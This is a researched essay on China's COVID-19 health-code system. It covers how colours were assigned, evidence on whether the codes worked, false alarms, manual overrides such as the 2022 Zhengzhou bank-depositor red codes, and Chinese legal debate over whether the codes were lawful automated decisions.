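# China's COVID health codes as a precedent for algorithmic administration

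## How a health code assigned a colour and controlled movement

A health code (jiankangma, 健康码) was a QR code on a phone whose colour stood for its holder's risk of carrying COVID-19. People in China opened it in Alibaba's payment app Alipay, Tencent's messaging app WeChat, or a separate app from their local government. Software run by local governments assigned the colours. From February 2020 to the end of 2022, guards, shop staff and transport workers checked the codes before letting people into office blocks, shopping malls and metro stations. A green code allowed movement, while people with a yellow or red code were turned away and usually had to quarantine.

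### Origins

The codes came out of the lockdowns of early 2020, which confined at least 760 million people to their homes, according to *Comparative analysis of China's Health Code*. Within two weeks the central government wanted to restart the economy. On 2 February its epidemic task force told local authorities to resume work "by categories and in batches", according to Cong (2021) in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*. This required separating safe people from risky ones, which was done by hand. Neighbourhood workers went from door to door, interviewed households and issued paper passes. This process produced duplicate and mistaken records and brought staff face to face with possible carriers. Meanwhile, factories were short of workers because migrants had gone home for the New Year holiday and stayed there. In a March 2020 survey cited in *Topologies of power in China's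 grid-style social management during the COVID-19 pandemic*, about 40 per cent of small and medium-sized private firms reported labour shortages.

Hangzhou and Shenzhen, the home cities of Alibaba and Tencent, were the first to introduce health codes. *The Health Code's 'Long March'* (Yun, 2020) recounts Hangzhou's rollout from the perspective of Alibaba's engineers. The city's Yuhang district formed a team with three Alibaba businesses on 3 February. Three days later, Hangzhou's party secretary proposed a code for the whole city and wanted it ready the next day. Yuhang's version went live early on 7 February, and 269,000 people entered their details within 24 hours. A version for company employees followed on 8 February.

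Sources date the city launches between 9 and 11 February. *COVID-19 and Health Code* dates Alipay's launch of the Hangzhou code to the 9th, while *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* dates it to the 11th. Cong dates Tencent's launch in Shenzhen to the 9th. Some of the disagreement is probably because sources count different versions (district, employee, public) as the first.

Other places copied the idea at once, and all 31 provincial-level regions had a code within 39 days, according to *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*. But they had their own codes, and no single national system ever replaced them. Local governments wrote the rating algorithms, Fortune (2020) reported, while Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu hosted the apps. In practice the two jobs overlapped. Alibaba's engineers in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had three days to build a system,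 including the rating rules, while officials kept changing the requirements. According to Yun, unusual cases were the hardest to rate, such as what colour to give a person who drove through Hubei and slept one night in the car, or whether a suspected case in one flat should turn the whole apartment complex red.

### From the form to the door

An office worker in Hangzhou in the spring of 2020 would have started by filling in a form inside Alipay. Sun and Wang (2022) describe the process in *Governing with health code*; one of them lived in the city and kept notes and screenshots from April to June that year. The worker had to enter her name, national ID number and mobile number, and report her health, recent travel and any contact with COVID patients. Before submitting the form, she had to tick boxes to consent to the local disease-control centre using her personal data and her phone's real-time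 location, to declare that her answers were accurate, and to accept legal responsibility if they were not. Some cities required more; Zhong (2022) notes in *China's COVID Apps* that Beijing required facial recognition.

A user's answers produce a first rating, which data from other sources can later change. Cong lists what the authorities could draw on: records of confirmed and suspected cases and their contacts, medical tests, visits to fever clinics, travel and border records, and the places where a phone had stayed for some time. It is much less clear which of these a given city used. *COVID-19 and Health Code* also counts location records from everyday use of Alipay and WeChat among the inputs. But TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that during a Beijing outbreak in 2020 Alibaba and Tencent jointly denied a rumour that they were handing over such data.

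A resident with a green code can go to work. A yellow code means a week of quarantine and a red code means two. During quarantine she reports her health in the app every day. A yellow code turns green after seven consecutive days of normal reports, and a red code after fourteen. Community workers visit to check that she stays in and to bring food and medicine. Green codes expire, so healthy people also have to keep reporting.

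At a metro station, an attendant would watch passengers scan the code when they boarded and again when they got off. In the early months, many restaurants posted their own QR code, which customers had to scan before their health code would appear. Each scan recorded where the person had been, so the checkpoints collected data for the system as well as enforcing it. From late April 2020, as the outbreak slowed, staff at many places only asked to see the screen.

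The codes controlled movement only where people checked them at entrances. In late February, TechNode (2020) found that checkpoints in Shenzhen were lax and that Shanghai still relied on paper. No specific law required people to hold a code, according to Cong (see the legal section below), but a person without one could hardly take a bus or buy groceries. In Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, about 90 per cent of the population registered within 15 days. *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic* (Xiao, 2021) reports that 98.2 per cent of the codes there were green on 24 February.

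Later the authorities also tied the colour to regular testing. *Red, Yellow, Green*, by Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, describes Shenzhen residents queuing in the evening at a testing station near their homes. If someone failed to register a valid negative result, their code turned yellow a few days later. They could also be refused entry because of an outdated result while their code was still green.

### Why one city refused another's code

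A green code from one province might not be accepted in another. Each government used its own data, emergency level and method of assessing risk, so local officials had neither made nor seen the checks behind a colour issued elsewhere. Travellers collected several codes on one phone or filled in extra questionnaires, and two codes for the same person sometimes showed different colours.

Provinces began to fix this through agreements with one another. Henan agreed on 28 February 2020 to accept Zhejiang's code, and from 1 March Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei recognised one another's. In mid-March the central government's online service platform offered a national code to regions that had none and a connection to those that did. The head of Hangzhou's data administration, quoted by Cong, said that behind the technical issues slowing progress was local governments' unwillingness to share data, their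 "calculation of self-interest".

On 29 April 2020 the national standards body issued three recommended standards for the codes, covering the overall model, the data format and the interface between applications. No region had to follow them. The introduction to the first, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Personal health information code* (2020), criticises inconsistent codes and data and the lack of a mechanism for mutual recognition. The cabinet's e-government office proposed that standard and wrote it with provincial and city agencies, including those of Zhejiang, Guangdong and Shanghai, and with companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Alipay and Baidu. Tencent had already led the drafting of a Shenzhen guide in March, and Alibaba had helped write Hangzhou's in April. TechNode reports that the national drafting took fourteen days instead of the usual two years or so.

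The data they listed is modest:

- travel history, down to the district or county
- health information such as temperature and symptoms
- overall test results
- an overall risk assessment, along with details that identify the person

The drafters listed many possible data sources, from diagnosed cases and antibody tests to temperature readings at checkpoints and phones that had stayed too long in a risky area, but gave no advice on which to use. Each region would keep its own records, with no central database, and the national platform would serve as a catalogue through which one province could look up another's entries. The regions also set risk levels and handled complaints, the two matters that most affected users, so a person who disputed a colour had to complain to the same level of government that had set the rule.

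Researchers disagree about how much the standards changed. Sun and Wang argue that the codes centralised power because the national platform unified coding rules and data formats, and a separate travel card, which used phone location, gave every local government the same view of a person's movements. The East Asian Institute (2022), a research institute in Singapore, concluded that centralisation did not go very far because provinces continued to resist sharing data with the central government. Later evidence supports the institute, at least on ratings. In December 2020, health authorities were still urging regions to accept each other's codes (Xinhua, *China's health authorities urge universal health code recognition*, 2020), and in July 2022 Zhong found localities still keeping their own codes alongside mutual recognition. Sun and Wang's evidence for the unified rules comes from government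 announcements, which describe what the platform was meant to do.

### One rating rule in full

Since regions set the risk levels, the actual rules have to come from local notices. One of the most precise comes from Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, where in early November 2021 many residents with no symptoms and no known contact with a patient found their codes yellow. The city's epidemic command centre explained that they might be "time-space companions" (时空伴随者). Xu, Zheng and Pan (2021), in *何为时空伴随风险?* ("What is time-space companion risk?"), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, set out the definition. A phone number qualified if it met all of these conditions:

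- it was in the same square of a map grid, 800 metres by 800 metres, as the number of a confirmed patient
- the two numbers stayed there together for more than ten minutes
- within the last 14 days, either number had a cumulative stay of more than 30 hours

The Chinese text does not specify where the 30 hours must be spent. Caixin's *More Chinese Cities Adopt Broader 'Space-Time' Criteria* (2021) interprets the place as the city. Under that reading, a pair of phones would be excluded if both were only passing through the city.

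Someone working on the twentieth floor of a tower could get a yellow code because a patient ate lunch in a restaurant 500 metres away. If both addresses fell in one square and the lunch lasted a quarter of an hour, the worker met the first two conditions, and as a resident almost certainly met the third. The code then turned yellow and a text message told the worker to get tested. After two negative tests within three days, more than 24 hours apart, the code went back to green automatically, according to GoChengdu's *Why Your Health Code Might Now Turn Yellow?* Because the square covered 64 hectares, the rule caught a great many people who had never been near a patient. The CCTV report acknowledged that a drifting phone signal could be enough to trigger the rule.

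Other cities used different definitions. Changsha, in Hunan province, counted phones that had crossed paths outdoors at the same base station, within a certain distance and for a set time, according to Huanqiu's *防疫新名词get!何为"时空伴随者"?*. A year and a half after the national standards, an official at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention told Caixin that the definitions still needed unifying.

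Shanghai's rules of September 2022, by contrast, list statuses, with no distances or minutes. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) assigns red to people who test positive, to confirmed, asymptomatic and suspected cases, to their contacts and the contacts of those contacts, to returnees from abroad in quarantine, and to people from high-risk regions. Yellow goes to discharged patients still in home quarantine, to risk groups identified from other provinces' data, and to anyone who skipped the city's PCR screening. People who skipped screening had done nothing to raise their exposure, so the city was using the colour to make them take the test.

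These are fixed rules. A clerk with the phone records could apply Chengdu's by hand, though far too slowly. Yun's account of the engineering also suggests fixed rules. In Hubei, the team wrote the rules for low-risk areas in four hours and those for medium-risk areas in twelve. For high-risk areas, it gave up on a general algorithm and drew up a white list of essential workers. Yun mentions no model trained on past cases. Cong and Xiao both refer to "big data", and Xiao also refers to predicting infection, but neither documents such a model. One may have existed among the several hundred local systems. Caixin noted that not every city gave precise definitions, and outsiders mostly do not know which data a city used, how accurate its location records were, or how the software handled conflicting sources.

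### Did the codes work?

Jiang, of the Center for International Knowledge on Development, a Chinese state research centre, argued that the codes gave officials a more precise picture, helped them balance disease control against reopening, and spared people from reporting their health to one agency after another. The claim that people could travel on "a single pass" was optimistic, given the disputes over recognition. The argument about targeting is stronger. If the Zhejiang figures are right, the province was restricting under 2 per cent of code holders at the end of February, a month after restricting nearly everyone.

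Cong replies that nobody could tell whether they were the right 2 per cent. Cong compares the health codes with the contact-tracing apps that Western governments built on technology from Apple and Google. Phones running those apps detect one another over Bluetooth, and a user later gets a warning if a nearby phone belonged to someone who tested positive. The warning concerns a close contact, which either happened or did not, whereas a health code estimated how likely such a contact was and how likely it was to lead to infection. A person who got a yellow code and stayed well had not proved the rating wrong, because it expressed only a risk. For this reason, and because the data and assumptions were undisclosed, Cong calls the colours "basically unfalsifiable".

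Cong grants that Bluetooth apps had unreliable signals, too few users, and too little shared data to count false alarms. The health codes had hundreds of millions of users and government-held records, so a local evaluation was at least possible, and "unfalsifiable" is rather too strong a word. Anyone with access to ratings and later test results could compare infection rates among yellow and green holders, but secrecy was an obstacle. Even with open records, the codes' own effect would be difficult to isolate, because they always worked together with guards, home visits and mass testing.

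Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic history investigation*, studied the use of the time-space companion rule in Chengdu's November 2021 outbreak. The first search found 82,000 companions within four hours. After four rounds the total had passed 450,000, of whom 27 were infected, or about one in 17,000. Later testing of the whole city found no further cases. Li and colleagues consider the method a success but acknowledge that one city cannot prove it. They had no comparison group, and ordinary contact tracers were working at the same time, so it is unclear how many of the 27 the city would have found without the rule.

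Xiao's economics working paper is the most careful attempt to isolate the codes' effect. Xiao collected launch dates for 322 cities, spread between 9 February and the end of March 2020, and compared cities that already had a code with cities that did not yet have one. The calculation removes permanent differences between cities and shocks common to all of them, and controls for movement within each city and the local emergency level. Xiao used nitrogen dioxide in the air, which comes from burning fuel, to measure economic activity. Before the launches, the two groups followed parallel trends. Four weeks after, nitrogen dioxide was 24 per cent higher in cities with a code, and the growth of infections had dropped by around 70 per cent from about the second week. Arrivals from the worst-hit cities led to only about half as many local cases as before.

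A city might have launched its code just when officials saw the outbreak fading, so Xiao used the spread of digital finance in 2018, before anyone could have known about the epidemic, to predict which cities would launch early. Early launchers again did better. But cities with many Alipay users may also differ from others in wealth, industry and administrative competence, any of which could speed a recovery. By this method, a code in place for the whole period made nitrogen dioxide 3.3 times higher than no code at all, an effect large enough to raise some doubt about the estimate. The study also ends in March 2020, so it doesn't cover the later years of mass testing and more contagious variants.

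Xiao then put the estimates into a model of the epidemic and the economy. One input is Xiao's estimate that the codes detect 53 per cent of infections. In the simulation, the codes save more than 200,000 lives and 0.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, mainly by preventing a second wave after the lockdowns. The 53 per cent estimate is based on city-level data, but answering Cong's question about individual ratings would require records of who got which colour and who fell ill.

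*Precise control balances epidemic mitigation and economic growth* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is even weaker evidence. In its simulation of an outbreak in Shanghai, code-based quarantine led to 97 per cent fewer deaths than no control, and economic output was $186 billion, compared with $80 billion under a general shutdown. Even the strictest code-based quarantine failed if each infected person would infect more than 16.5 others without controls. However, the researchers represented the health code by assuming two numbers that a field test would have to measure, the share of infections that testing detects and the share of people at risk who go into quarantine.

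In one of Xiao's simulations, the rating is just as accurate but only the phone's owner sees it, as with the Apple and Google Bluetooth apps, so no guard can ask for it. If 40 per cent of those warned then choose to stay at home, deaths rise by 16,000 and the economic benefit falls by 65 per cent. The 40 per cent is an assumption, but most of the economic benefit in the model comes from the check at the door, and rather little from the quality of the prediction.

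## How codes turned red by mistake and by order

A health code check at the door works only if the phone and the server are working and the colour is correct. Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, collected accounts of what happened when one of these conditions wasn't met. Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 people from 15 provinces between the end of April and the end of June 2020, finding them through friends, friends of friends and social media. The interviewees were 29 on average, and all but one had only had green codes until then. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how often the codes went wrong, and they probably leave out the people who fared worst.

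### Errors and evasion in 2020

Hangzhou's system went down during the morning rush hour on 20 February 2020, less than two weeks after its launch. A month later, the codes in Hebei province and the south-western city of Kunming stopped working for hours. One interviewee experienced three crashes, and guards let her through after she wrote her name, address, phone number and ID number in a paper register. Other guards let nobody in until the system came back.

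Wrong colours were harder to deal with. In mid-March a student in Tianjin scanned in at his housing compound and his code came up red. The guard refused him entry, so he jumped the wall, went home and rang the helpline. The operator could only file an appeal for other staff to check. He was sure he had not been anywhere risky, but he feared that the neighbours would see police or a doctor at his door. The code turned green again at two in the morning, and nobody told him why. Another interviewee, whose father had received a wrong rating, began to doubt other people's green codes too.

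People without a working smartphone had no health code, and so no colour to dispute. In 2019, about 897 million of China's 1.4 billion people had a phone with internet access. One man left a quarantine hotel in Guangzhou with a broken phone and hardly any money, and walked more than 20 kilometres to the city centre with a map from the hotel. Some neighbourhood offices gave elderly residents paper certificates, but one grandmother who left her compound with hers could not enter the metro because staff there accepted only the code.

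Most of Liu's interviewees complained that the checks were too loose. A documentary director who had been to more than ten cities thought the code was useless in 95 per cent of the places he visited, because nobody checked whether he had really scanned. Shopkeepers didn't want to turn customers away, and a guard at one Shanghai compound waved through anyone who spoke the local dialect. People showed screenshots of old green codes, and when cities added a running clock to the display, someone wrote an app that imitated it.

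Users also lied on the forms. A law student did not report her chronic cough because she doubted that the software could tell it from COVID. Her choice was sensible, but leaving out symptoms for fear of a wrong rating made the data used to rate everyone less accurate.

Local officials did not always trust a green code. A journalist who had spent the lockdown near Wuhan got a green code after a month's quarantine, but a local official told him that "big data" had produced it and that he had to stay at home for two more weeks. A retired teacher drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities. Neighbours noticed his number plate, and five people from the neighbourhood office came to order him into quarantine. Liu attributes this caution to the pressure on local officials, whom the party could punish personally for a new outbreak.

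### Why most red codes can be wrong

Even a rule that rarely makes mistakes will flag mostly healthy people when almost everyone is healthy. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 100 of them infected, suppose a rule catches every infected person and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would give red codes to 100 infected people and about 100,000 uninfected people, so only about one red code in a thousand would be right. If the rule wrongly flagged only one healthy person in 10,000, there would still be about ten wrong codes for every right one. With 100,000 infections and the original 1 per cent error rate, about half the red codes would be right. China's zero-COVID policy aimed to keep infections rare, so the better it worked, the larger the share of false alarms became. Chengdu's search of November 2021 found 27 infections among more than 450,000 flagged people, or fewer than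 one in 16,000, a much lower share than in the hypothetical city.

"Wrong" here means only that the person was not infected. Quarantining someone who shares a flat with a patient is a reasonable precaution even if that person stays well, and a single missed case could start an outbreak that closed a city. Some people Liu describes accepted false alarms for these reasons, as "better safe than sorry". Local officials behaved as if they agreed, but a missed case could also end an official's career. The person with the code bore the burden of a needless quarantine, which seems to have carried no comparable risk for the official.

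Guidance from the coastal province of Fujian put this arrangement in writing. In March 2022, Fujian Daily (2022) told readers that some ratings might be misjudgements. Anyone with a mistaken red code had to report it to the neighbourhood office, then quarantine and take tests while staff investigated. For a mistaken yellow code, neighbourhood staff checked the facts, and the local epidemic office stamped the case and sent it up to the province. Two negative tests within three days, or fourteen days without symptoms, would also clear a yellow code. To avoid misjudgements, the paper advised people to go around restricted areas and keep away from crowds.

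### Changing a colour by hand

The errors continued over the next two years. In 2021 a man returned to Xi'an from a neighbouring city and found that his code was yellow and his travel app showed he had come from the Philippines, according to China Digital Times, a site that follows the Chinese internet. In Shenzhen in October 2022, a member of Tao's team received a negative test result at about 2 a.m. and a yellow code at about 4 a.m. Almost every household in her compound had someone queuing for a retest that day. The worker taking the samples guessed that the district government did not want people to go out.

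Another of the three researchers took both tests that Changsha required of new arrivals in July 2022, but her code still turned yellow. Helpline staff demanded a third test. When the code stayed yellow after that, she rang again and one of them changed it by hand. In October a friend of hers got a yellow code for supposedly crossing paths with a patient at a quarantine hotel she had never been near. A neighbourhood worker told them that "a lot of departments" could give someone a yellow code but that her own office could not give or cancel one. The next day the same worker submitted a complaint without much hope, and the code turned green within seconds.

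So staff with the right access could overwrite a code's colour. These manual overrides, made on an official's order instead of under the rating rules, could free someone the software had wrongly confined or confine someone it had not restricted. Either way, the user would see the colour change without explanation.

Some lawyers and activists had complained of this before the summer of 2022. Xie Yang, a human rights lawyer in Changsha, wrote in November 2021 that his code had turned red on the morning of a flight to Shanghai. He was going to visit the mother of Zhang Zhan, a citizen journalist in prison for her reporting from Wuhan. Gan recounts his case in *China's bank run victims planned to protest*. China Digital Times describes a Chengdu lawyer whose code went from green to red in Xi'an on the way to a trial, and Hong Kong Free Press (2022) mentions similar claims by dissidents. The timing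 is suspicious in both lawyers' cases, but these are individual accounts, and unexplained ratings were so common that a single red code is weak evidence of political intent. VOA Chinese (2022) quotes James Palmer, an editor at the magazine Foreign Policy, who knew of no clear case of the codes being used for political control unrelated to COVID until the one in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province.

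### The Zhengzhou red-code case

On 18 April 2022 four rural banks in Henan shut down their online services, and they later refused withdrawals at the counter too. Investigators suspected a shareholder of colluding with bank employees to take in the public's money illegally through online platforms. Estimates of the frozen sum include $178 million or more (investingLive, quoting Reuters), up to $1.5 billion (Hong Kong Free Press, citing the magazine Caixin) and more than 39 billion yuan, close to $6 billion (China Digital Times). In late May hundreds of depositors protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, and they planned to return on Monday 13 June.

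The red codes appeared that weekend. Gan describes a tech worker from Beijing who had about 6 million yuan in one of the banks. He reached Zhengzhou on the Sunday with a green code and a negative test from the day before, but his code turned red when he scanned the venue code at the station exit. Police took him to a quarantine hotel, where about 40 depositors had gathered by evening. The next afternoon, police and officials escorted him to a train home. They exempted him from scanning codes on the way, because a red code would have kept him out of the station. They probably did not believe the red rating, since they put him on a train to Beijing.

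Other evidence pointed the same way. Chang and Luo (2022) noted in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that official data showed no risk areas anywhere in Henan that Monday. A teacher in Jiangsu province, who had not travelled, scanned a photograph of a Zhengzhou venue code that another depositor had shared on WeChat. His phone showed red, while his wife's showed green. Some depositors' screens listed the holder as a traveller from abroad in quarantine, a reason repeated in an editorial in the Chinese edition of Global Times. People who had travelled to Zhengzhou with depositors but had no money in the banks kept their green codes.

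Staff on the city's hotline blamed "some problems" in the big-data information database. They also said they knew of no order to give red codes to all arrivals from elsewhere, which ruled out the most innocent explanation. Staff on the health hotline did not know which department had set the colours. ChinAI's *The Abuse of Red Health Codes* summarises an inquiry by reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The provincial health commission referred the reporters to the provincial big-data office, where staff said that Zhengzhou was responsible. The reporters could not get through to Zhengzhou's big-data office. By Tuesday 14 June, when the Chinese press had reported the story widely, many of the codes had turned green again.

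Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors opened an investigation on 17 June and announced the result on 22 June. Two officials of the city's epidemic command centre had decided on the red codes without authorisation, and three other people had carried out the decision. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the names and penalties.

| Name | Post | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
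| Feng Xianbin | Head of the command centre's social control department; executive deputy head of the city's party commission for political and legal affairs | Loss of party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Deputy head of the same department; head of the city's Communist Youth League | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Zhao Yong | Stability maintenance official | Demerit |
| Chen Chong | Health code management official | Serious demerit |
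| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a Zhengzhou big-data company | Demerit |

The party-state calls preventing protest and unrest "stability maintenance". In Zhengzhou, a leading official of the political and legal affairs commission, the party body that oversees the police and the courts, also ran the department that could order a change in a code's colour, so no agency had to persuade another to override the codes.

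The inspectors counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, 446 of whom had scanned in Zhengzhou. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) gives the figure only as "thousands". Reports also differ on the other 871. According to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022), they were elsewhere and scanned a Zhengzhou code that others had sent them. Zhang, in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*, writes that the red codes prevented them from travelling. Some of them had no plans to travel and only wanted to know whether they were on the list. Depositors who never scanned would not appear in this count, so the list may have been longer than 1,317. It is also unclear whether the count includes relatives. One woman told Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red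 Health Code Saga* that her code had turned red along with those of four family members in her household registration.

### How the override worked

Since the same venue code turned red for depositors and green for others, the software must have checked each person who scanned it against a list of names, ID numbers or phone numbers. The false reason shown on the screens suggests that someone added the depositors to an existing red category, quarantined arrivals from abroad, rather than creating a new one. This is an inference, because the reported findings name the people who gave and carried out the order but do not describe what they did in the software.

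Some of the false red codes spread to systems outside Henan. Officials had spent two years urging provinces to recognise one another's codes, and where they succeeded, a false entry in one city could confine someone a thousand kilometres away. A depositor in Shenzhen asked his local government about his red code and learned that Henan had issued it and that it had passed to the national government platform, which restricted him in Shenzhen as well. A depositor in Qingdao had a red Zhengzhou code on 11 June, and her Qingdao code turned red a week later, after the investigation had begun. A man in Shanghai had a red code in Henan's system, but his Shanghai code stayed green.

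Sixth Tone noted that the 22 June announcement did not explain how the customers' details left the four banks or how the officials got them. If the report that family members also received red codes is right, it suggests that someone used household records too. The inspectors found that Feng and Zhang Linlin had acted without authorisation, so no one above them was blamed.

### Reactions and a second wave

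Even Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist Global Times, wrote that using the codes to stop people's movements for reasons unrelated to the epidemic would damage public support for epidemic control. Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, warned in the Southern Metropolis Daily inquiry against a "social stability maintenance code". Koetse's *The Curious Case of the Henan Bank Depositors* records that users of the social network Weibo suggested American hackers must have turned the depositors' codes red. The political scientist Patricia Thornton reports that one Zhengzhou resident filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority over a code that had been wrong for three days.

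That fortnight is a poor guide to public opinion over the three years. Guo, Huang and colleagues ran sentiment-analysis software on Weibo posts about the health code from 2020 to 2022 and found that posts from both public and official accounts leaned neutral to positive, while the comments underneath varied more. But Weibo deletes posts that censors dislike, and the software can easily misread a joke about American hackers. The study is better evidence that people widely accepted the codes in ordinary times than that they forgave their misuse.

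The central government responded two days after the findings, at a press briefing on 24 June. China Daily's *Abuse of epidemic controls criticized* quotes Lei Zhenglong of the National Health Commission as saying that changing codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic was "strictly prohibited". Lei added that nobody should expand the codes' use "without lawful authorization". The briefing was mainly about nine bans on excessive local measures, which the government had announced on 5 June, a week before Zhengzhou's police began putting depositors on trains. The bans, listed in the transcript from China's State Council (2022), cover, among other things, forcing people from low-risk areas to turn back and widening the groups subject to quarantine.

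*Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng Hao, 2022) reports that on 7 and 8 July, two weeks after the briefing, about ten depositors in other provinces again found their codes red, with a message that Henan rated their health risk as high. One depositor said around 400 of them had been planning to arrive in Zhengzhou on 8 July. Another, in Shenzhen, said the authorities had taken him to a quarantine centre. Zhengzhou's big-data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade on the night of 7 July and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

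Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that codes turned green as soon as people rang the city hotline. Many depositors suspected that the red codes were a warning or an attempt to limit their movements in Zhengzhou. In the one case with a clear timetable, a woman in Shandong saw a red code at six, called two hours later, and had a green one within minutes. The bureau says it completed the repair at that same time, so her case is consistent with both a fault and a deliberate act. The bureau's explanation does not account for why a fault would affect customers of these banks in particular. An upgrade could have restored old entries, but that would mean the June list was still in the system two weeks after the city had announced the punishments. Other people's codes may also have turned red that night without any reporter hearing of them,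 since the known cases came from depositors who were already in touch with one another.

On 10 July depositors protested anyway outside the People's Bank of China in Zhengzhou. Videos showed a group of men beating some of them and dragging them away, according to What's on Weibo.

Yu and Zeuthen (2023), in *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, interpret the affair as a local exercise in stability maintenance that became a national embarrassment, after which the central government disciplined a few local culprits for show. The first part is hard to dispute, given who gave the order and whom it affected. The claim that the discipline was for show is more of a judgement. In its favour, the penalties were internal, three of the five people received only demerits, and nobody explained the customer data. However, Feng Xianbin lost his posts, and the central government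 had a practical reason to stop overrides like his, because guards and local officials across the country had to keep trusting colours they could not check.

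## Whether a code colour was a lawful automated decision

The inspectors in Zhengzhou punished officials for turning codes red without authorisation, but they did not have to explain what had authorised the red and yellow codes that followed the rating rules. Whether those codes were lawful depends partly on what kind of act assigning a colour was. If a red code was an administrative decision, meaning an act by which an authority settles a particular person's rights or duties, the authority needed a legal basis and had to give the person reasons and a way to appeal. If it was only information for a guard or a health official, the person had to wait until somebody refused them entry or ordered them into quarantine, and challenge that instead.

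### A decision, or information for someone else's decision

Official descriptions support both readings. Jiang explained in 2020 that a user whose code turns red or yellow "might be informed to quarantine", which makes quarantine a second step taken by somebody else. Human Rights Watch (2020) likewise wrote that local authorities relied on the app when deciding whom to quarantine. This reading also fits the facts that no specific law obliged anyone to hold a code and that in 2020 local officials sometimes quarantined people whose codes were green.

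The rules that Fujian Daily set out in March 2022 left hardly any room for a further decision once a code was assigned. Seven situations led to a red code, which itself meant a ban on going out and quarantine in a facility or at home. Nine groups got yellow codes, which restricted going out. A guard checking either colour had nothing left to decide. Because the Omicron variant spread so fast, the province also gave red and yellow codes straight away to people whom its data linked only "potentially" to a case.

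Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* ("Legal control of algorithms in automated administration"), argues that traffic camera systems have become the real decision-makers, although a police officer formally imposes the fine. The officer checks only whether the picture clearly shows the vehicle, time and place, and accepts the machine's standard for what counts as a violation. Wang classes the health code as fully automated, citing Zha Yunfei's 2020 article 健康码:个人疫情风险的自动化评级与利用 ("Health code: automated rating of personal epidemic risk and its use"). The system assigns the colour from preset criteria without an official's involvement. Fu Chuangyu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* ("A typology of when fully automated administration is permissible"), also counts health codes among the decisions that machines make entirely in place of officials, and describes them as acts confirming a person's state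 of health.

Treating the colour only as information would also leave people challenging the wrong party. Those who turned them away were often shop guards or neighbourhood workers, and Thornton, in *Grid Meets Web*, places neighbourhood organisations just outside the margins of official state power. The worker in Changsha who could neither give nor cancel a yellow code would have been a poor defendant. For red codes under rules like Fujian's, it is better to treat the colour as a decision, because the restriction came with it. That reading is less convincing for the loosely checked codes of spring 2020, or for a yellow code that mainly told someone to take a test.

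### What law the colours rested on

Governments could cite two national statutes, on infectious diseases and on emergencies, and the notices that local epidemic command centres issued under them. The infectious disease law then in force provided for isolating patients and carriers of Class A diseases, the most dangerous group, and for keeping their close contacts under medical observation. COVID-19 was in Class B, but the government applied Class A measures to it. Guo Feng (2020), of the Supreme People's Court's research office, judged that the rules for epidemics were basically in place but did not yet form a complete system with clear responsibilities.

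A confirmed patient with a red code fits those categories easily. It is much harder to fit in the Chengdu office worker whose phone had been in the same map square as a patient's, or the Shanghai resident who skipped a PCR test. For them, the legal basis had to come from local notices. Yu Lingyun (2022), in *数字政府的法治建构* ("Building the rule of law for digital government"), gives a reason to doubt that such notices were sufficient. Chinese governments have promoted digitalisation through plans, opinions and work schemes addressed to their own departments, and the technology has developed much faster than the rules. Such documents can govern how an agency works, but they are a weak legal basis for confining a citizen, because China's Legislation Law allows only national statute to establish compulsory measures that restrict personal liberty.

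Liu Deliang, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, wrote after the Zhengzhou red-code case that the code's legal nature was still hard to determine and that it had no clear basis in law. But Liu Deliang, in *健康码非常态非常用底线不可突破* ("The health code must remain exceptional"), does not conclude that the codes were unlawful from the start. In early 2020 little was known about the virus, and the state had few other ways to stop it spreading. Liu Deliang would allow a code only when three conditions hold together:

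- the outbreak is sudden
- the disease is unknown
- the code serves as a temporary measure to block that disease's transmission

Use of the health code must stop once the emergency has passed or scientists understand how the disease works. The long middle period of zero-COVID, officially called "normalised" epidemic prevention, does not qualify as an emergency.

By mid-2022 the second condition had clearly lapsed. It is also the most doubtful of the three, because a well-understood disease can still spread quickly enough to justify emergency measures, as Fujian argued about Omicron. All three conditions are proposals for a future statute. Liu Deliang wanted legislation to say who may start, change and end such a measure, who is liable for misuse, and what remedies people have. The codes had no such legislation, which is a stronger objection to them than the fact that the virus was no longer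 new.

Even with a statute, each restriction would have to be proportionate. Huang, Gu and Lu (2022), in *健康码的常态化治理* ("Normalised governance of the health code"), propose testing continued use for legitimacy, necessity and balance. The results would differ by colour. Chengdu's yellow code ended after two negative tests, a modest burden that might be justified even though almost nobody it flagged was infected. Fourteen days of quarantine on the same weak suspicion would be very hard to defend. Song Hualin (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* ("Bringing risk-tiered regulation under the rule of law"), which deals with risk ratings in general, argues that the degree of interference should match the degree of risk. Shanghai's yellow code for people who missed a screening fits that principle poorly, since missing a test exposes nobody to the virus. The city could reply that an untested person's risk was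 unknown, but that would justify little more than asking for a test.

### When software may decide

Whether the state may restrict someone is a separate question from whether it may leave the decision to software. Germany's administrative procedure act permits a fully automated decision only where a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. China has no equivalent rule, though Zha and others have argued for one close to Germany's.

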